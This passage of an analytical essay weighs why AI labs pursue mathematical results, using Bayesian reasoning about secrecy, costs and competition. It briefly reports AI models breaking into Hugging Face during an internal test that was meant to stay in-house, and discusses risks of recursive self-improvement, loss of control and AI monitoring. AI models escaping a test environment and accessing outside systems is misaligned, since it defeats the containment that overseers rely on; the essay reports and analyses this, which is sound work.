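| Wei and Noam Brown, OpenAI | a test of general methods | no |
| OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | evaluating a model and reporting progress | no |
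| Anthropic on the zeta function | an example of the speed of progress | no |
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | mathematics as a large part of science | no |
| Google DeepMind on AlphaProof | a hard case of complex reasoning | no |
| DeepSeek on grading proofs | a testbed for AI, with possible uses in science | no |

Outsiders link mathematics to recursive self-improvement more readily than the labs do. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, so it might foreshadow faster progress. Williams adds that nobody knows for sure.

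The number theorist Michael Harris believes the labs when they call mathematics a step towards general intelligence, but doubts that their interest goes any deeper. In a 2026 essay for Boston Review, he argues that Silicon Valley regards mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, and so as a necessary step towards artificial general intelligence, whose value it measures in money. The ambition is much older than today's companies, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted in the late 1950s that computers would match people at mathematics within a decade, long before any AI system could have helped to build the next. A company that hopes to sell general intelligence has a reason to pursue mathematics even if AI never does AI research. Most of the statements in the table fit this simpler motive at least as well as they fit the self-improvement explanation.

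### Measuring progress

Labs need harder tests because the old ones keep becoming too easy for their models. Noam Brown recalled that in 2024 developers still reported scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They then moved to a harder collection called MATH, to an American competition and finally to the national Olympiad. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, according to Fortune (2026). That leaves little room to measure whether the next model is better. Open problems are an obvious replacement, since there are always harder ones and a model cannot have memorized the answers. *AI in math*, from Epoch AI, the group that runs FrontierMath, says that few subjects test reasoning as clearly as mathematics.

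Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath test under a contract that barred Epoch AI from disclosing this, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to train on, but Epoch AI held back a separate set. The arrangement shows that OpenAI valued a good measure of mathematical ability. It also shows why outsiders distrust measurements that a lab pays for and then uses to announce a model, as OpenAI did with o3.

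#### The missing control group

The labs' attempts on open problems have been poor measurements of their models' abilities. OpenAI's ten theorems in August were supposed to show what Astra could do, but Claude Fable, an already released model, solved five of them within a day in a test by Levent Alpöge. The two models found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, a conjecture about the volume of convex bodies.

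Marcus responded that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group", in a post quoted in *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* by Zvi Mowshowitz. A control would have been an older model, such as OpenAI's Sol, working on the same problems with the same budget. Without one, readers could not tell whether Astra was better than earlier models or whether OpenAI was the first to try a model on these problems. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus suggested that the real advance might have been finding out which open problems suit this kind of search. He also complained that OpenAI had not reported its failures, and so had published "a numerator without a denominator".

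Alpöge's test does not show that the two models were equally good, because OpenAI had listed only problems that Astra solved. Suppose OpenAI had tried 200 problems and Astra had solved 10. If Fable could also solve 10 of the 200, including five of Astra's, the models would be equally good. If Fable could solve only those five, Astra would be twice as good. Fable would solve half of Astra's list either way, so we would have to test it on all 200 problems to distinguish the two cases.

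Mowshowitz defended the achievement but not the method. He thinks it is much easier to point a model at a problem known to be solvable than to search for one. He also thinks OpenAI should have tried Sol but had an obvious reason not to, because the result would have made "worse marketing".

#### Navier–Stokes as an evaluation

OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes effort as an evaluation, and it began as one. Groups of agents tried every open Millennium Prize Problem and some easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled a version of that question in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium problems.

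From then on, OpenAI did several things that made a proof more likely and the measurement less clean, so by the second half of the week it evidently wanted the theorem. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It collected the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Nobody could repeat this process on another model and compare the two, although one could still call it a test of the most that the whole system could achieve with help.

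Better measurements are possible. Google DeepMind reported both how many problems its AlphaProof Nexus system tried and how many it solved. According to Martin Cid Magazine, the system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried (about 2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences (about 9%). In the second round of First Proof, the organizers ran the models themselves and had 30 mathematicians check the answers.

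The measurement motive also overlaps with the self-improvement motive. A lab that hopes to automate AI research has to know how well its models do research of any kind, and Pachocki's "North Star" was a guide to improving models as well as a score. But any lab that sells models has to know how good they are, so its wish to measure them is weak evidence about its plans for AI research.

### Publicity and investment

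In the Sequoia Capital interview, host Sonya Huang remembers that Sam Altman's slides had an Olympiad gold medal on them when he pitched OpenAI to the firm in 2021. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it mentioned the model's mathematical ability in the first paragraph of the announcement. On launch day, OpenAI also briefly changed the FrontierMath scores it listed for its own Sol and for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fortune reports that the changes made Astra look significantly better than both.

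Simon Willison read the Navier–Stokes effort as a chance for OpenAI to show the power of its latest model. Harris similarly argues that the prestige of winning the $1 million prize attracts much larger investment. The prize itself is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025. This would explain why OpenAI announced its proof but said it did not intend to claim the prize. Harris also found OpenAI's publicity about its Erdős result in May, ahead of a planned public share sale, even more "shrill" than usual.

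Marcus called the August announcement "marketing, not science", because OpenAI released 249 pages of mathematics without explaining how it had obtained them. He thinks the company was under heavy economic and competitive pressure and needed a success.

The main problem with the publicity explanation is that theorems are poor advertising. The statistician Nate Silver wrote that the proofs were impressive but "among the hardest things for normies to appreciate", and that a new drug or a popular consumer product would do far more for public opinion. Silver thinks labs focus too much on impressing their peers. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work, pointed out that almost everyone has to rely on an expert to tell them whether a proof is impressive. This is a good argument against the general public being the intended audience, but a weaker one against investors, who can hire experts, or engineers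 choosing between models.

The publicity has also often been bad. Bubeck once announced that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten of Erdős's open problems, when they had mostly found existing answers in the literature. The misleading post led to a public quarrel with Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof began the day before OpenAI announced it. If publicity were the only aim, OpenAI would probably have announced its later results more carefully.

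Anthropic's handling of the Riemann hypothesis fits the explanation even less well. Alpöge posted the proof on a personal website (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*) the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. A company that wanted to impress investors would have preferred the news to come before the sale. But securities rules discourage promotional statements around a share offering, so the company's silence may have been due more to its lawyers than to its researchers.

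### Competition between labs

Rivalry explains the year's most expensive project well. OpenAI says it heard rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that these and its new model's progress inspired it to launch its own effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, after talk that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, Altman explained, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

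The rumours were about Anthropic's Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it offered them a joint announcement recognizing their priority. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck pushed to exclude Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Whether or not that is true, Altman's remark suggests Anthropic's involvement mattered to OpenAI. The contest continued in November, when Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on the same day as the Riemann proof.

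Willison wondered whether mere rumours of an unpublished solution might now lead anyone who wants to get there first to spend millions of dollars. If so, the size of a project may depend more on what a lab thinks its rivals are doing than on the value of the theorem.

Competition explains the timing and intensity of labs' work on mathematics better than it explains why they chose mathematics. Labs could compete to find drugs or write operating systems instead, so they need some reason to value winning at mathematics. They might want to attract investors or customers, or they might believe that the lab whose models reason best will also be the first to automate AI research. Competition also cannot explain projects that began without a rival.

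### Staff curiosity, and what the projects cost

Several of the year's results began with one person's whim. On July 19, during the football World Cup final, Alpöge had Claude Fable work on the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a mapping built from polynomials can be reversed by another such mapping. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* says that a friend, the mathematician Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem. The model found that the conjecture is false, and Alpöge announced this on social media. The work on the zeta function began when Jarred Sumner set Claude what Anthropic called "an unreasonable challenge". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since his student days and guided the search for its proof himself.

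OpenAI's Olympiad project was more deliberate, but it too came from the staff. Wei had an idea for a training technique and asked to pursue it. Colleagues were sceptical, and two months before the competition one told Brown that he would take odds of two to one against a gold medal. Brown said OpenAI let the team continue because it gives researchers freedom to do work they think will matter.

| Project | Who began it | Published scale |
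|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal, July 2025 | Wei, later with two colleagues | a final push of about two months |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Alpöge, on a friend's suggestion | one model, working during a football match |
| OpenAI's ten theorems, August | a team at OpenAI | about $2,000 in tokens for the successful searches |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Sumner | 31 million output tokens |
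| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, August | a small team at Anthropic | eleven days of work by Claude agents |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI, after rumours about a rival | about $15 million in tokens, including the other problems tried |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | no published cost |

The costs differ so much that one motive need not explain every project. Willison's figure of $15 million for 300 billion tokens works out to $50 per million. At that price, the 31 million tokens for the zeta function would cost about $1,550, less than a quarter of what a heavy user of agents at OpenAI consumes in a day. An employee can spend that much without asking anyone, so curiosity is enough to explain it. The Navier–Stokes effort cost nearly ten thousand times as much, and someone with authority over the company's computers had to choose it over other work.

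The computer scientist Ernest Davis told Marcus that he would be astonished if salaries for OpenAI's ten theorems came to less than $20,000, and that they might exceed $200,000. Those figures are 10 and 100 times the reported token bill, but both are still small for a company of OpenAI's size. For comparison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens, as Willison noted in August, to look for weaknesses in cryptography, which has obvious value for security.

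The self-improvement explanation becomes more useful when the work costs millions. Pachocki said that OpenAI reserves a large share of its computing power for the methods that matter most to general intelligence, and that it asks whether each method will scale and whether the company can build on it or it is "a one-off". A single theorem about fluids looks like a one-off, but OpenAI could apply what it learned from coordinating 10,000 agents to AI research.

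However, OpenAI launched the effort when it heard the rumours, and says they helped inspire it. The company would not have needed news of a rival if its purpose had been to learn to coordinate agents. But the model had been in training only since August 28, so OpenAI had little time to start sooner, and the rumours may have hastened something it would have done anyway.

Harris quotes Geordie Williamson, an Australian mathematician who has worked with industry labs, warning that curiosity is not the labs' main motive. This is compatible with the stories of Sumner and Alpöge, because employees can be curious while their company has other reasons for letting them try its best models on mathematics. Curiosity explains why somebody typed the first prompt, but not why Anthropic and OpenAI employ mathematicians and built models that could answer it.

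### Recruiting mathematicians

Proving famous theorems might help labs hire mathematicians. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes "droves of academics" considering jobs at the leading AI companies. Ryu moved from UCLA to OpenAI after using ChatGPT in his own research. Many of OpenAI's researchers trained as mathematicians, so the company could want mathematicians for AI research in general.

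The timing is consistent with recruitment as a motive, but nobody at a lab has given it as a reason for the work. Academics may also be applying to labs because they fear for their profession or because the labs pay well, and a lab can offer higher salaries without proving theorems. OpenAI declined AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on private models, though it would have had good reason to accept if its aim were goodwill among mathematicians.

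Harris describes companies hiring mathematicians to make models better at mathematics. In January, Handshake AI wrote to his department offering senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to interpret scientific papers. Another company, Surge AI, advertised for people to "train AI to explore the Riemann Hypothesis and beyond". These offers show that somebody will pay well for mathematical training data. They support the idea that mathematics is useful for improving models, but not that labs prove theorems in order to recruit.

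### Selling tools for science and software

Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Mathematicians are too few to pay for a frontier model, but mathematical ability could also appeal to engineers and scientists, which is how Tom Brown presents it. OpenAI sells Astra for work on documents and spreadsheets as well as for research, so proving a theorem can help sell the product to buyers who have no interest in mathematics.

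Software verification is a more specific market. Harris, drawing on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, notes that the ancestors of Lean and similar languages were invented to check computer hardware and software. A company whose models can formalize difficult mathematics might use the same skill to prove that a program has no security flaws. In August Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a team on the same task for two years, and early that month Davis had thought it safe to say that no AI system could do it.

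Anthropic's stated reason was that AI will produce more and more proofs, and that formalizing them makes new results easier to check and trust. That is a reason to build a tool for mathematicians, and Anthropic did not mention software when giving it. A company mainly interested in verified programs would have started with a compiler or an operating system.

The choice of theorems also counts against the commercial explanation. Harris finds unconvincing the argument, made by some people, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would matter for encryption, which relies on prime numbers, because computers had already confirmed the hypothesis far enough for any commercial purpose. Pachocki also said that most of OpenAI's research had been aimed at future technology and had become increasingly separate from short-term product plans. By spring 2026, however, he was saying that the company had refocused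 on putting its models to practical use, so the commercial motive may have grown stronger just as the mathematical results became famous.

### What each explanation predicts

A company can have all of these motives at once, sometimes within one project, but each would lead to different behavior if it were the main one. A lab that mainly wanted a measurement would fix its list of problems in advance and report its failures. One that wanted publicity would choose famous problems and hide its failures, while one interested in self-improvement would care most about what it could reuse. How the labs later use the results would therefore be the most informative evidence, but they have disclosed the least about this. The table shows how closely events up to early December 2026 match each prediction.

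| Main motive | Choice of problems | Spending | Publication | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | problems close to AI research, or long projects that teach reusable methods: partly met | steady, and planned alongside other AI research: unknown | theorems public, useful methods secret: partly met, but commercial secrecy predicts the same | transcripts and methods feed into later models: met for the Olympiad methods, unknown for 2026 |
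| Measuring progress | a broad list, fixed in advance: partly met | similar budgets for each problem: not met for Navier–Stokes | failures and comparisons with older models: mostly not met by OpenAI, partly met by Google DeepMind | scores guide the next model: met, by Pachocki's account |
| Publicity and investment | famous problems: met for Navier–Stokes and Riemann, not for most of the October release | highest for the most famous problems: met | prominent announcements, few failures: met in August, less so in October, not met for Riemann | a place in product launches: met for Astra |
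| Competition | whatever a rival is working on: met for Navier–Stokes | sudden increases after news of a rival: met for Navier–Stokes | haste and disputes over priority: met | none needed: cannot be tested |
| Staff curiosity | employees' own favourites: met for Jacobian and both Riemann projects | small: met for the zeta function, not for Navier–Stokes | informal posts by individuals: met for Jacobian and Riemann | none needed: cannot be tested |
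| Recruitment | problems that mathematicians admire: met | modest: met for most projects | open methods and generous credit: mostly not met | more mathematicians join the labs: partly met, cause unclear |
| Tools for science and software | applied problems and program verification: mostly not met | in proportion to expected sales: unknown | methods that customers can use themselves: partly met | the same abilities appear in products: met for Astra |

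## How to interpret a research project that a lab does not explain

Many facts about the labs' mathematics research are consistent with more than one motive. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August without the prompts behind them, it could have been protecting a route to self-improving AI, hiding its methods from a rival, or saving its staff the work of preparing the files. People who already suspect one of these reasons will tend to treat the missing prompts as confirmation. To avoid that mistake, an outsider has to ask how likely a lab with a different motive would have been to withhold the prompts too.

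### Weighing evidence by likelihood

The likelihood of a fact under an explanation is the probability that the fact would occur if the explanation were true. A fact favours an explanation only if it is likelier under that explanation than under its rivals, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability, gives the exact relation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood under the explanation / likelihood under its rivals)

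The rule works only if the explanations exclude one another, but a lab can have several motives at once. One solution is to define "self-improvement" as the case where a lab would do much less mathematics if it didn't expect the work to help with AI research, and to count every other case as a rival explanation.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An outsider starts by giving the self-improvement explanation a probability of 30%. A lab then publishes its proofs but withholds the prompts. The outsider thinks that a lab pursuing self-improvement would do this with probability 0.9, and a lab with other motives with probability 0.8. The new probability is

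(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33%.

The missing prompts raise the probability that self-improvement explains the project by three percentage points. Suppose the outsider instead learns something four times as likely if that explanation is true as if it is false, such as a plan that lists mathematical work as a step towards an automated researcher. The odds then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or from 30% to about 63%. The table repeats the calculation for people who start with different views.

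| Starting probability (invented) | Lab withholds prompts | Lab publishes prompts | Evidence four times likelier under self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 31% |
| 30% | 33% | 18% | 63% |
| 60% | 63% | 43% | 86% |

With these figures, an outsider learns more about a lab's motive when the lab publishes its prompts than when it withholds them. Most labs withhold their prompts whatever their motive, so withholding them is weak evidence. Publishing them is stronger evidence because it is twice as likely for a lab with motives other than recursive self-improvement (0.2 against 0.1).

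It is easy to give repeated secrecy too much weight. If a lab withheld its prompts ten times and each decision were independent, the probability that recursive self-improvement explains its mathematics research would rise from 30% to 58%. But a company probably decides once what it will publish and applies that policy to every release, so the last nine releases would add almost no evidence to the first.

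People can also agree on the facts and disagree about the likelihoods. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on how far AI could take over AI research. The leading companies were already using AI throughout their research, and some observers saw this as a sign that full automation was coming. More examples like this would not settle the disagreement if the sceptics also expected them, so participants tried to identify new evidence that would settle it.

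Sometimes the public evidence favours one motive. OpenAI first announced its Astra model in the third paragraph of its August post about the ten theorems. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* adds that, according to The Information, Sam Altman had been in Washington that week showing the model to federal officials. A company that wanted to promote a model would be quite likely to do both, while one that wanted the theorems only for its own research would have little reason to do either. This supports publicity as a motive for the announcement, but not necessarily for the work that came before it.

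### Q* and the first reasoning models

Outsiders had to interpret an unexplained mathematics project at OpenAI once before. On November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Reuters then reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters's sources said that the letter was one item on a longer list of grievances, and that some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough towards general intelligence. The model could solve certain mathematical problems when given a lot of computing power, though only at the level of grade-school students. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had built the model and that it could solve problems it had not seen before.

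Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one about such a breakthrough. A law firm's investigation, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not over product safety or the pace of development. Altman called the Q* story an "unfortunate leak", which implied that the project existed, but he would not say what it was.

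In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. In September OpenAI released an early version of o1, which the press had been calling Strawberry. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a competition for strong high-school students, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. It was also better at programming and science. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

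People who took Q* as a sign of a new general method were right. But the ability Reuters described, solving grade-school math problems, was poor evidence, because GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of such problems, that March. The computing power was a better clue, since it suggested that OpenAI had found a way to get better answers by using more computation. The fear that Q* could threaten humanity had much less evidence behind it, and ten months later OpenAI was selling subscribers a model from the same line of work.

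Nothing reported in 2023 showed that OpenAI wanted Q* in order to build better AI. That link became plausible later, as reasoning models developed into agents that now do much of the company's research work. An outsider who concluded in 2023 that a secret mathematics project was meant for recursive self-improvement would have been guessing, even if the guess looks better now.

### Gwern's inference about training data

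In January 2025 Gwern proposed a more specific theory, that a model like o1 was valuable mainly as a source of training data for its successor. When o1 reached a right answer after many wrong turns, OpenAI could cut out the wrong turns and train the next model, o3, on what remained. o3 would find such answers sooner and could move on to harder problems. A lab in this position might choose not to sell its best model, because the computing power needed to serve customers could go into training a better one.

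Gwern tried to infer OpenAI's beliefs from o3's quick improvement over o1, excited posts by OpenAI staff, and Altman's remark that the company was starting to aim beyond general intelligence at superintelligence. One reader objected that the wildest posts came from anonymous accounts with no proof that they belonged to employees, while known employees were mostly silent or played down the excitement. Another asked where the training signal would come from on tasks that no program can check. Gwern also warned that the gains might be a one-time jump unless they carried over to very different tasks.

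Within days, DeepSeek published a working example of the mechanism. To build its R1 model, it first trained a version by reinforcement learning. It then had that version solve many problems, kept about 600,000 of the good solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and retrained the original base model on all of them. The same examples greatly improved several smaller models. So a lab can use one model's solutions to train another, as Gwern supposed. OpenAI has not published o3's training data, so the original claim about o1 and o3 is plausible but unconfirmed.

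Another of Gwern's examples was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gwern thought Anthropic had trained it using a larger Claude model that the company kept private, but later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

The prediction about withholding models came true only in part. Labs keep strong models to themselves, but they also still sell models close to their best. Labs can also restrict a model for safety reasons. *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to eleven organisations in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so the restriction is only weak evidence for Gwern's theory.

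Gwern was right about the mechanism mainly from understanding how such models learn, since any capable lab was therefore likely to try it. The excited posts added little evidence, because staff would also be excited about an ordinary product that was about to sell well.

### What the labs keep secret now

The labs are open about wanting to automate AI research, and OpenAI has set itself public deadlines. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus shows that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's new code, and that the company's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, overtook its payroll in April.

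The labs' wish to build self-improving AI is public, but they say much less about their methods. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, TIME, October 14, 2026) describes a report that offers "a rare look" at how the companies are working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. The word "secretive" therefore applies to the labs' methods, not their aim. This makes the article stronger evidence that labs aim to automate AI research, which is the first premise of the self-improvement explanation, than that they intend to do so through mathematics.

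The public learned of one of OpenAI's secret models by accident. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test that was supposed to stay inside the company. OpenAI said the group included Sol and a more capable model that it did not name. OpenAI later described the unnamed model as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. Gizmodo asked how the prototype was related to Astra, a different model, but had received no answer by the time it published its article.

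A prototype that was never meant for customers fits Gwern's picture of models that exist to produce other models. It also fits a failed design, a test of a new training method, or a model built to measure some risk, and companies in every industry build prototypes that they never sell. Knowing what the prototype did before the break-in would be more informative. If it mostly wrote training data or ran experiments on other models, that would strongly favour the self-improvement explanation. Because OpenAI disclosed the model only after the incident, outsiders cannot tell whether it was unusual.

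Severin Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers. According to *AI Isn't Just Improving*, 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and AI research systems for their own use. The interviewers chose people with varied views, so the figure is not an estimate of opinion across the field. Field (2026) also writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that AI companies often say publicly that they are on track for recursive self-improvement. A company that is raising money has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, so such claims warrant as much scepticism as a company's silence about a project.

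### Ordinary reasons for silence

The most obvious reason for silence is competition, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR study the risk that AI agents inside them might get out of control. Apart from exceptions that the report notes, they redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two assessments differed in subject and in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that companies guard information mainly when a rival could use it. A rival could use a method for training on proofs, so a lab would have reason to keep one secret whether it wanted to automate AI research or to sell a better chatbot.

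A lab may also worry about distillation, in which other companies train their own models on the text that its models produce. Long reasoning is especially useful for this, as R1 showed, and a transcript that ends in a checked proof is even more useful because the other company doesn't have to check the result itself. Linford's newsletter for October 13 led with Anthropic's decision to seal Claude's reasoning against distillation. A lab with this worry will publish a proof and withhold the reasoning, which is roughly what mathematicians complain about.

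Lawyers may also advise silence. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, mentions demands from the US Federal Trade Commission that ran past 50 pages, and the EU's first inquiry under its AI Act into OpenAI and Anthropic. A proposed class action accuses OpenAI of training on what children told ChatGPT. Under this kind of scrutiny, a casual sentence about where a model learned its mathematics could become evidence in court. OpenAI said it could not rule out some use of de-identified data before its Navier–Stokes result, and the careful wording makes it seem that lawyers had reviewed the statement.

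Some projects go unexplained because they are unfinished. Q* was ten months from becoming a product when the press reported on it, and OpenAI could not have said with confidence what it would become. Researchers who announce results too early may also have to retract them, as OpenAI did with one of its First Proof solutions.

These reasons are common enough to justify a high probability of secrecy under the rival explanations, like the invented 0.8. But they justify withholding a method better than they justify withholding a motive. A lab could say in one sentence whether it expects mathematics to help automate its research, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from it. Silence about the motive is therefore a little more suspicious than unpublished prompts, though Pachocki and others have given reasons when interviewers asked.

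### Evidence that would separate the motives

Computing budgets would help most if they showed which projects a lab protects when computing power runs short. A large budget for training on mathematics would reveal little by itself, because a lab that wants to sell a good reasoning model would have one too. If mathematics kept its share while product work lost some, the lab would have to value mathematics for something other than sales. If spending on it jumped only after news of a rival's theorem, competition would be the better explanation.

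Whether the lab reuses the work in later training is more informative. A lab that wants a better model would store the hundreds of ideas that failed before the proof succeeded, label the point where each went wrong, and train on them, while a lab that wants only the theorem has little use for them. Such reuse would be strong evidence that publicity and curiosity are not the only motives, but a lab could do the same to improve a product. Distinguishing self-improvement from product development requires knowing how the lab judged the training. If it compared two copies of a model, one trained on the proofs and one not, on its own AI research tasks, it evidently cares whether training on mathematics helps with AI research, but if it measured only customer satisfaction, it probably does not.

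Staff moves are weaker evidence. If mathematicians regularly moved from open problems to teams that design training methods, this would suggest that the lab treats the two kinds of work as related. But many of OpenAI's researchers trained as mathematicians anyway, and people change teams for their own reasons. A reader would have to compare how often the mathematicians made this move with how often physicists or programmers hired at the same time did.

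Internal targets would be the most direct evidence, especially any written before a project began. A goal such as "prove a result of this difficulty before starting work on the automated researcher" would be hard to explain by any other motive. The published targets contain nothing like it, and OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes no mathematical milestone. This counts slightly against the self-improvement explanation for OpenAI, since one might expect its targets to include mathematics if it were central to the plan.

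### What disclosure rules would reveal

AGMAI's list of requests, the mathematicians' main proposal, concerns individual results. Labs' answers would show what each proof cost and why the lab chose the problem, which would help test the publicity and measurement explanations. The list does not cover what happens to the transcripts afterwards. AGMAI could fill much of this gap by also asking whether the lab has trained, or plans to train, other models on its attempts. A yes or no would tell competitors very little.

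Evaluators inside a lab can learn far more. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, though Lorica notes that their access to internal systems and unreleased models still had limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions but could redact non-public information. In return, METR kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside evaluators publish, so evaluators at other companies may not get the same terms.

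Securities law obliges a company that sells shares to describe serious risks. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra explains that a doubling of the pace meets this threshold only if the cause is plausibly AI doing AI research, and not just more computing power or other inputs. A prospectus is more credible than a blog post because false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence than a plain statement that something has happened.

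The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. This summary could show in broad terms whether a model was trained on text generated by other models. About 400 scientists have called for an international registry of AI incidents, which would have covered the prototype's break-in at Hugging Face.

| Rule or practice | Computing budget | Reuse of proofs and failed attempts | Staff moves | Internal targets |
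|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGMAI's requests | estimated cost of each result | no | no | only the reason for choosing a problem |
| Evaluators with METR's access | yes, but the lab may redact it | possibly, if they ask | staff numbers, possibly moves | possibly, but the lab may redact them |
| Share prospectus | company-wide spending | no | senior executives only | if important to investors |
| EU training-data summary | no | broad categories, for models on the market | no | no |
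| Incident registry (proposed) | no | no | no | no, though it could reveal secret models |

Only evaluators could learn all four, and their reports so far have covered the speed of research and the risks of AI agents. They could also ask about mathematics. METR, for example, could have taken a few minutes in its interviews at Anthropic to ask whether the work on the zeta function had led to any change in training.

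### A missed acceleration and a false alarm

Outsiders have to decide how seriously to take an unexplained project before they have this evidence. If they miss a speedup in AI research, governments and other companies lose time to prepare. If they warn about ordinary research, they waste effort and make their next warning less credible.

A simple rule compares the two. Let p be the probability of an acceleration, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which happens when

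p > F / (F + M).

If a missed acceleration is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of one third. With the invented probabilities from earlier, the missing prompts give 32.5% before rounding, just below the threshold, while the stronger evidence gives a probability well above it. If a missed acceleration is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and an outsider who started at 30% should have acted without waiting for either piece of evidence.

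The risk of missing an acceleration is real, and Anthropic may have come close to doing so. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, although its private estimate was close to a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. By November, METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold.

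If the labs had already doubled their pace, almost four months passed before the public heard so from an independent source. That is nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. According to Lorica, METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI, and that security and monitoring would then matter much more. Both take time to put in place, so months of warning are valuable.

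False alarms can cause harm when companies are racing each other. OpenAI began its most expensive mathematical project after hearing rumours about a rival's theorem. A rumour that a rival had achieved recursive self-improvement would put far more pressure on a lab to hurry, and perhaps to skip safety tests. The Q* story led to little more than a few weeks of speculation among outsiders, but in 2023 the labs could not yet respond to a rumour by setting thousands of agents to work within hours.

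How much evidence is needed also depends on the response. Asking a lab whether it trains on its proofs takes almost no effort, so even a small chance that the suspicion is right justifies it. Halting a whole line of research would sacrifice a lot if the suspicion is wrong, so it needs much stronger evidence than withheld prompts. Someone mainly worried about acceleration doesn't have to settle the lab's motive first. METR, for example, measured the speed of Anthropic's progress without asking why the company was interested in the zeta function.
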